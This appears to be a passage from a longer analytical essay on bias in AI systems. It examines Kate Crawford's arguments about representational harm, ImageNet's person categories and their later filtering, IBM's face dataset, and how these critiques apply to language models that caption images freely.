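The pictures of Black Nazi soldiers are hard to explain as a copy of the training data, because hardly any such photographs exist. The pictures came from a change Google made to counteract stereotypes in the data. Decisions developers make after the initial training can therefore cause a model's output to depart from a stereotype or overcorrect for it.

The hiring audits support the same conclusion, but less conclusively. The word vectors and GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names, as most models should if they simply reproduced the associations in web text. The newer models don't, most likely because of later training. Developers may also have changed the text they train on, and they publish too little about it for anyone to rule this out.

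Later training can change what a model does without erasing an association. Claude Opus 4.1 had the same weights with reasoning on or off, but its average association score was 0.59 in one mode and 0.18 in the other. A model can learn a stereotype from its data, while later training and the form of the question determine whether it appears in an answer. Developers are therefore responsible for more than their choice of data, since they also decide which answers raters see and which groups their tests cover.

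The copies of OLMo 3 from different stages of training would allow a more direct test. Researchers could give each copy the same paired résumés and the same sentences in two dialects, and see at which stage each preference appears, disappears or reverses.

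## Kate Crawford's account of bias as a social problem

Kate Crawford argues that sorting people into categories is a social and political act, and that a developer who only corrects errors within the categories does not address the larger problem. Karvonen and Marks had to choose such categories before they could correct a language model's treatment of different groups, and they chose Black and white, and women and men. Crawford developed her argument between 2017 and 2024 in a lecture, an essay, a book and a study of the ImageNet photographs.

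### Withheld resources and damaged standing

In December 2017 Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft and co-founder of the AI Now Institute, gave a keynote lecture called "The Trouble with Bias" at a machine learning conference in California. Wired's *Artificial Intelligence Seeks an Ethical Conscience* reports that the conference drew nearly 8,000 researchers and that the lecture had few if any equations. The technology publisher Packt summarised her working definition of bias as a skew that produces a type of harm. Her definition covers cases that the statistical one misses, such as the hypothetical hiring classifier that rejected every qualified woman.

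Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias* quotes Crawford on two kinds of harm. An allocative harm occurs "when a system allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource", as when a bank's program keeps refusing mortgages to women. A representational harm occurs when a system helps keep a group subordinate because of its identity, whether or not anyone loses a resource. Crawford also wrote a conference paper that year, *The Problem With Bias*, with Solon Barocas, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach on the same distinction.

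Representational harm is harder to measure than allocative harm because it builds up slowly in people's beliefs, whereas a refused mortgage happens on a particular day and researchers can count refusals. Edenberg and Wood (2023), in *An Epistemic Lens on Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that antidiscrimination law also focuses on allocative harm, in areas like jobs, housing, education and credit. They argue that representational harm matters because it affects how people interpret what they see. For example, someone who has absorbed an association between Black people and crime is more likely to mistake an ordinary object in a Black person's hand for a weapon.

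Representational harm can lead to allocative harm. Crawford cited Latanya Sweeney's 2013 finding that searches for Black-sounding names brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who looked up an applicant and saw such an advertisement might decide not to interview them. Packt's notes overstate this link by calling representational harm the root of all allocative harm. The hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have withheld care from Black patients even if transport problems alone had kept their bills low.

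### Five kinds of representational harm

The lecture divided representational harm into five kinds. The first four examples below are from the lecture, and the fifth is Edenberg and Wood's.

| Kind | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Repeats a belief about a group's traits or roles | Google Translate assigned genders to jobs when translating from Turkish, whose pronouns have none |
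| Recognition | Fails to detect people or to acknowledge them as people | Nikon's camera software reported that Asian people were blinking |
| Denigration | Applies insulting words to a group | A search box suggested offensive endings for "Jews should" |
| Under-representation | Shows too few members of a group | An image search for chief executives showed one woman, at the bottom of the page |
| Ex-nomination | Treats one group as the norm by leaving it unnamed | "Athlete" for a man but "female athlete" for a woman |

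ImageNet provides another example of ex-nomination. As Crawford notes in *Atlas of AI*, it had a category for "Black Woman" but none for "White Woman".

The kinds overlap. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) lists Google Photos' "gorillas" label under denigration, but the program had also failed to recognise two people as people. Under-representation is difficult to define because someone has to choose the right share. If few chief executives are women, a search that shows few women matches the facts. Crawford responded to this point in the lecture by asking, "Do we assume neutral is what we have in the world today?" Being more visible does not always benefit a group. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), which uses her five kinds, mentions surveillance as a form of exposure that people may not want.

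Katzman and colleagues (2023) later revised the list for programs that tag pictures, in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*. Their version keeps stereotyping, demeaning and erasing, and adds two harms that come from classification itself. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022), which uses the same list, describes one as denying people the opportunity to self-identify, by imposing an identity on them without their consent. The other is reifying social groups, which means presenting a link between someone's looks and a social group as natural when it is a product of history and culture. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) began with 14 kinds of representational harm from its literature review and found that they fitted this scheme. On this view, a program can harm someone even when it labels them correctly, and counting errors would not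 reveal that harm.

### ImageNet on three levels

In September 2019, Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen applied this idea to training sets in *Excavating AI*, an essay that accompanied an exhibition of training photographs in Milan. The essay divides a training set into three levels: the taxonomy, or overall scheme of categories; the individual classes; and the labelled images. Crawford and Paglen argue that each level involves political choices.

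ImageNet is their main example. Its builders took its 21,841 categories from WordNet, a database that Princeton researchers began in the 1980s to organise English words by meaning. WordNet's taxonomy placed "human body" under "natural object" and divided adult bodies into male and female only. The category "hermaphrodite" was elsewhere, under "bisexual", which was itself under "sensualist". ImageNet's classes for people included nationalities and jobs, but also "loser", "hypocrite" and "debtor". Someone had labelled an image of a woman asleep on a plane "snob", and one of a woman on a beach towel "kleptomaniac".

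The way the team collected labels helps to explain such absurdities. According to Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, the team entered a word from WordNet in image search engines and showed the results to paid workers, along with the word and its definition. The workers clicked on every picture that showed what the word described, rather than describing the pictures in their own words. A worker who received pictures of strangers and the word "kleptomaniac" had no good way to answer. The team tried to address this by requiring more agreement among workers on words that were hard to picture, but many such labels were still accepted.

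Distinguishing the three levels is useful because fixing a problem at one may not fix the others. Moving the woman on the towel to another class would correct one image, and deleting "kleptomaniac" would correct one class, but neither would change a scheme with only two kinds of adult body. ImageNet's builders did not invent that scheme and may never have thought about it. They imported it along with a convenient list of nouns, so a choice with political effects can reach a model without anyone at the laboratory deliberately making it.

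### ImageNet Roulette

Crawford and Paglen released a web program called ImageNet Roulette to let people see these labels applied to themselves. A programmer in Paglen's studio trained a neural network only on ImageNet's person categories, leaving out proper nouns. When a user uploaded a photograph, the program classified each face it detected and returned the picture with a box around each face and a label beside it. If it detected no face, it classified the whole scene.

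The program spread widely online in 2019, and people found themselves labelled with insults. Crawford and Paglen intended this, because people rarely see how a system has classified them. The program was designed to label every face, however poor the evidence, just as the program that labelled cooks in dark photographs had to output "woman" or "man".

Roulette showed that a model could learn these categories, but it is weak evidence about products in use. Most research with ImageNet used a subset of 1,000 classes from an annual competition. Crawford and Paglen wrote that this subset left out the person category, but Yang and colleagues counted three person classes in it: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. A classifier trained on the subset might still mislabel a guest as a bridegroom, but it couldn't assign the label "loser" to anyone.

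Developers also trained networks on the full collection before adapting them to other tasks. The adapted network normally loses the old labels, but it may keep some of the visual associations it learned with them. Roulette didn't test whether those associations affect a finished product. The essay also doesn't count how often different groups received insulting labels, so the project shows that the categories were offensive but not whom they affected most.

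### Diversity in Faces

In *Atlas of AI* (2021), Crawford extended the argument from offensive labels to a well-meant attempt at fairness. After the *Gender Shades* audit, IBM researchers built a dataset called Diversity in Faces. They took about a million photographs from a collection of 100 million on Flickr and measured features such as nose width and brow height. Three online workers guessed each person's age and gender, with only male and female as options for gender. Crawford writes that IBM removed anyone who seemed to be neither.

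Crawford concludes that "fairness" had come to mean more accurate face recognition and "diversity" had come to mean a wider range of faces. This is her main example of the industry treating bias as a bug to fix rather than as "a feature of classification itself".

The removal of people who didn't fit shows how good error rates can hide a bad set of categories. Suppose a classifier with only two labels, "man" and "woman", is tested on 990 men and women and 10 people who are neither. If it labels all 990 correctly, its error rate is 1 per cent overall but 100 per cent for the other 10, because neither label fits them. If the developer deletes those 10 people from the test, the error rate falls to zero. Men and women have equal error rates in both tests. More training can't help the 10 while the labels stay the same.

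IBM's facial measurements are easier to defend, because detailed records can help researchers explain why a program fails more often on one group, as they did with Sony's FHIBE collection. Crawford has a stronger case against IBM's statement that race, ethnicity and culture "are reflected in our faces", because anything the measurement of a nose suggests about a person's culture is a guess.

FHIBE, whose subjects gave consent and described themselves, also shows that a collection of faces doesn't have to depend on strangers' guesses about identity. Some of IBM's faults were therefore avoidable and came from its decisions, not from classification itself.

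Crawford and Paglen write that IBM's approach simply makes surveillance systems more efficient, which is another objection that better data can't answer. If a government shouldn't be identifying protesters from photographs, identifying all of them equally well is no improvement. This is a good argument against some uses of face recognition, but it concerns the system's purpose and would apply just as well to a program that had never shown any bias.

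### Morton's skulls

Crawford compares IBM's researchers with Samuel Morton, an American physician who had collected more than 1,000 human skulls by his death in 1851. Morton filled skulls with lead shot, poured it out and measured its volume. He compared the averages for five supposed races and reported that white people had the largest skulls and Black people the smallest. Defenders of slavery and segregation used his tables as evidence.

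Crawford relies on the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who argued in *The Mismeasure of Man* that Morton had unconsciously adjusted his results to fit his beliefs. Gould recalculated the averages from Morton's published figures without measuring any skulls himself, so Crawford is wrong to write that he "reweighed the skulls". Morton's original measurements were also of volume, not weight.

In 2011 the anthropologist Jason Lewis and colleagues remeasured about half of the skulls and found that most of Morton's measurements were accurate and that his few errors didn't favour his racial views. The philosopher Michael Weisberg replied in 2014 that they had missed Gould's main evidence. Gould had accepted the measurements Morton made with lead shot but suspected the earlier ones, made with seed, because they underestimated African skulls by more than white ones. In 2015 Jonathan Kaplan and colleagues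 criticised both sides, arguing that averages from such a haphazard collection couldn't be used to answer any sensible question about human races.

Crawford's account of the measurements is therefore too confident, but her larger point still holds and may even be stronger. She says that the far greater error was the worldview behind Morton's method, and that nobody should respond to him by asking for fairer skull measurements. If his measurements were accurate, he is a clearer example of this than if he had fudged them, because he was still wrong that skull size ranks races by intelligence.

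The comparison with IBM is weaker because Morton wanted to rank groups, while IBM wanted a program to work equally well for all of them. Both measured heads, but that doesn't mean they shared a theory of race. The history is a reason to ask what a measurement is for. IBM could have explained the purpose of measuring the width of a nose more convincingly than the purpose of recording a stranger's guess at gender.

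### What the ImageNet team removed

ImageNet's creators had begun to act before Roulette appeared. Photographs in the person categories began disappearing from Stanford's servers in January 2019, eight months before Crawford and Paglen published their essay. Yang and colleagues, including ImageNet's founder Fei-Fei Li, then described two rounds of filtering.

In the first step, 12 graduate students marked a category as unsafe if it was offensive, such as a slur, or sensitive, such as a sexual orientation or a religion. They marked 1,593 of the 2,832 person categories as unsafe, and these contained 600,040 images. In the second step, the researchers asked whether a picture could show that a label applied, which it can't for a label like "philanthropist". Only 158 of the remaining 1,239 categories passed, and the early 2021 release kept those.

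In her book, Crawford describes only the first round and complains that the researchers still supported classifying people from photographs. This is not quite fair to them, because in the second round they dealt with the kind of label she criticises, such as "debtor" and "acquaintance". They also wrote that inferring a "safe" label from a picture is not necessarily possible, useful or ethical.

In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) call the removal of the worst categories an important step, but they found many problems in the 158 that were kept. The remaining categories included "friend" and "stranger", which depend on who is looking. All the pictures for "rapper" showed Black men, and all those for "legal representative" showed men in business suits. The new release also kept 25,593 images from the deleted categories because they had a second label elsewhere. For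 instance, some pictures from "lover" remained under "bosom".

They then checked which version of the full collection developers had used to train 65 models in a popular public library.

| Version of ImageNet | Models |
|---|---|
| Official release of 2011 | 24 |
| Google's own version | 32 |
| Microsoft's own version | 6 |
| A smaller version made by outside researchers | 2 |
| Cleaned official release of 2021 | 1 |

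Twenty of the 65 models were made after the cleaned version was released, so most of their developers could have used it but didn't. This is the best evidence in Crawford's work that a technical correction can fail for social reasons. The team had filtered the dataset, but the effect depended on other people's habits, the old copies on their computers and the convenience of comparing new models with earlier ones. This doesn't show that the filtering was pointless or that these models insult anyone. Luccioni and Crawford acknowledge they can't tell how many commercial systems used the old versions. They recommend clearer ways of withdrawing a dataset, which is partly the responsibility of the websites that host it.

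### Automated essentialism

Luccioni and Crawford call the deeper problem "automated essentialism", a term they take from earlier work. It means using images to label people's identities without their consent, as though identity were fixed and visible. They ask why a woman holding a child should be labelled a "mother", or a person at a piano a "rockstar". Being a mother is a relationship, which a photograph usually doesn't show.

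Part of this criticism is easy to restate in engineering terms. If a picture of a woman holding a child doesn't show whether she is the child's mother, aunt or nurse, the wrong guesses are noise, and a larger training set won't remove them. The developer should choose a label that the picture can support, such as "woman holding a child", or ask for more information.

"Loser" is different because there is no fact for the label to match. If a classifier agreed perfectly with the workers who labelled the pictures, an engineer would measure no error. The statistical definition of bias can't account for what is wrong with this classifier, because error is measured only against a label that nobody should have applied.

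The charge of essentialism doesn't fit every label, though. "Scuba diver" describes what someone is doing and wearing, not their nature. Even a program that predicts "mother" may rely on a correlation without its developer believing that motherhood is visible. Luccioni and Crawford could answer that users see only a one-word label and none of the developer's reservations, much as users of PULSE saw one sharp face and no sign that it was a guess. That is a good reason to show uncertainty, but not enough reason to never classify.

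The two writers are inconsistent about the remedy. They hope that developers will create future datasets "without assigning categories to human beings", but they also recommend the Casual Conversations collection, whose paid volunteers gave their own age and gender, which are still categories. The volunteers chose their own labels, which answers the objection about consent, although the researchers decided what to ask.

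### The argument step by step

Crawford's claims about training sets amount to an argument with three premises:

1. A training set fixes the categories that a model uses.
2. Fixing categories for people is a social and political choice.
3. Equalising error rates between groups leaves the categories in place.

The conclusion is that technical correction is not a sufficient remedy for bias.

Crawford's first premise is that every training set, labelled or not, divides the world into separate classes. This is true for classifiers that learn from labelled examples, but not for all models. The text used to train a language model comes with no list of classes, and the hospital software learned to predict a sum of money. It is safer to make the broader claim that whoever builds a training set decides what the model will learn to predict. The hospital case supports this well, because the harm came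 from the decision to predict cost instead of illness.

The second premise is persuasive for race and gender. Crawford gives the example of apartheid South Africa, where officials sorted the population by race and often had to reclassify people because the categories didn't fit them. In a milder example from her lecture, reported in Domino's *On Ingesting Kate Crawford's "The Trouble with Bias"*, Facebook offered two genders in 2013 and 56 in 2017. Crawford also borrows the philosopher Ian Hacking's term "looping effect" for the way people change in response to being put in a category, which can then change the category.

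Other categories are much less political. A passport office that records whether applicants wear glasses has chosen to do so, partly for their benefit. Crawford argues that ImageNet has no neutral categories, because the selection of pictures always affects the meaning of the word. But a "rapper" class that contains only Black men is poor evidence that the category itself is at fault. The class is an unrepresentative sample, and a developer could improve it by adding other rappers.

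The third premise is true, as the example of the 10 people outside a two-gender test shows. The weak point is the step from that premise to the conclusion, because equalising error rates is only one kind of technical correction. Engineers can also change the categories. Obermeyer and colleagues greatly reduced a bias by changing the label, and Yang and colleagues deleted 2,674 categories.

Crawford could reply that the choice of which categories to change didn't come from a calculation. Somebody had to decide that a hospital should prioritize illness over cost, or that sexual orientation is a sensitive label. This reply is correct, and it supports a moderate version of her conclusion, that technical correction isn't enough by itself because it needs a standard that technical work can't provide. It doesn't support the stronger claim that bias is inherent in classification and nobody can remove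 it.

Crawford seems to suggest at some points that the problem of bias can be solved and at others that it cannot. In *Ethics and AI Classification*, Brown (2025) finds five arguments in Crawford's chapter. Three imply that better categories, a fairer society or different treatment of people and objects could solve the problem. The other two imply that no solution exists, because classifying always exercises power or always imposes a technical view of the world. Brown thinks Crawford leans towards the argument from power.

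If that argument rests on her remark that to name a thing is to reify its category, it applies to every noun and gives no special reason to worry about ImageNet. Brown answers that AI makes an old problem worse, because people take a computer's categories for objective facts when they can't see who chose them. This is plausible, but the harm then depends on secrecy and misplaced trust, which a company could reduce by publishing its categories and letting people challenge them.

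"Bias is a feature of classification" also has a harmless reading. Any set of categories ignores some differences between cases, and a learner without inductive bias couldn't classify anything new. Neither fact implies that every classification is unjust.

Crawford's practical advice fits the moderate version. She grants that technical designs "can certainly be improved" to account for discriminatory results, but objects to treating the improvement as enough. In a podcast, she said there is "no quick technical fix to bias" (Microsoft Research, 2018), which does not rule out slower ones. In the lecture, she asked researchers to test systems on different populations before release, trace where training data came from, and work with experts from other fields. She also asked them to consider who wants people classified and why, giving the example of René Carmille, who saved people from the death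 camps by sabotaging a wartime census in France.

Crawford's historical cases support the same conclusion. American psychiatrists removed homosexuality from their manual of mental disorders in 1973, and the Library of Congress stopped shelving books on gay and lesbian subjects under "abnormal sexual relations" in 1972. Both changes followed campaigns by the people the categories described. Bad categories can therefore be corrected, but the pressure to do so may have to come from outside the profession that uses them.

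### Other people's photographs

Michael Lyons sharply criticized *Excavating AI*, which discusses a set of photographs he helped create. The set, JAFFE, shows ten Japanese women making facial expressions. In *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020), Lyons objects that Crawford and Paglen exhibited the women's faces without their permission. The women had agreed to the use of their photographs in non-commercial scientific research. The Milan exhibition charged for entry, and a second one was part of a Prada fashion event in Paris. Photographs of the displays spread online, and Getty Images offered one for sale that clearly showed a woman who by then had a public career.

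Crawford said in an interview that anyone who recognised their own face could have it removed. Lyons answers that consent has to come first. He is right, and his criticism damages Crawford and her co-author's credibility on consent, because they had criticised ImageNet for including people's pictures without their knowledge. It doesn't refute their argument about categories, and Lyons is broadly sympathetic to their aims.

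Lyons's factual objections matter more to the argument. Crawford and Paglen write that the purpose of JAFFE was to help machines recognise emotions, and that it assumes a fixed link between a woman's expression and her true feelings. Lyons says that he and his colleagues took the pictures in 1996 to study how people perceive expressions, and always described them as posed. In his longer reply, *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (2021), he calls the essay's account a straw man. Lyons has an interest in defending his own work, but he is also well placed to know its purpose.

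Yet Lyons's history of JAFFE unintentionally gives Crawford and Paglen some support. Other researchers turned the pictures into a training set, even though a file supplied with them contained a warning about the labels. Lyons doubts that many of the engineers who used them had thought much about the psychology of emotion. The people who reused the data did not follow its creators' careful intentions, so if anyone made a political choice, they did.

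### What measurement can do for critics

Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, accept much of the criticism of technical work on fairness, including the charge that this work treats an unjust status quo as fixed. But they argue that computing is still useful to people who want fundamental change. Barocas had co-written the 2017 paper with Crawford, so the two sides have similar aims and differ mainly in emphasis.

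One use they describe is diagnosis, the precise measurement of a social problem. Crawford's own case depends on it. She cites *Gender Shades*, whose researchers had to label people by gender and skin tone before they could compare the products' errors. A rule against classifying people by appearance would have prevented the audit. Yang and colleagues also needed such labels to balance ImageNet's photographs by gender, skin colour and age. They had workers label the photographs, then decided against publishing the labels for individual pictures and planned a tool that would let users balance a category without seeing those labels.

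Mathematics can also prove what technology can't do. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that imperfect risk scores can't be fair in two reasonable senses at once, so engineers can't promise a court a score that satisfies everyone. This result gave critics a stronger argument than suspicion of mathematics would have.

### Models that write their own descriptions

Crawford based her argument on systems that choose labels from a fixed list. A chatbot can describe a photograph without such a list, so it may have no "mother" class to delete. The first premise, as originally stated, therefore fails for such a model.

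A program can still cause this harm without a predefined list of categories. It may caption a picture of a nurse "a mother and her child", which imposes an identity just as a label would. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) analyses harmful sentences by the acts they perform, such as stereotyping. One of its examples is "Gay men are not very masculine", which describes a whole group as if its members shared one nature. Such a sentence is essentialist even though its categories came from the writers of the training text rather than from a developer.

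Free text also makes some remedies easier. A model can output "an adult holding a child", a statement that their relationship is unclear, or a question about it. Developers can train it to do so, as they trained models to answer "unknown" to questions that give too little information in tests such as BBQ. They now make the social choice when they write the instructions for this training. For example, a company has to decide whether its model should guess a stranger's gender when a blind user asks who is in the room. Refusing to guess protects the stranger from a wrong label but gives the blind user less information than a sighted person would have.

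People reintroduce fixed categories when they use these models. An employer who asks a chatbot to answer "yes" or "no" to each applicant is using it as a classifier. Auditors use fixed categories too. The hiring audits compared names that sounded Black or white, male or female, so they can't detect unfair treatment of applicants who belong to none of those groups.
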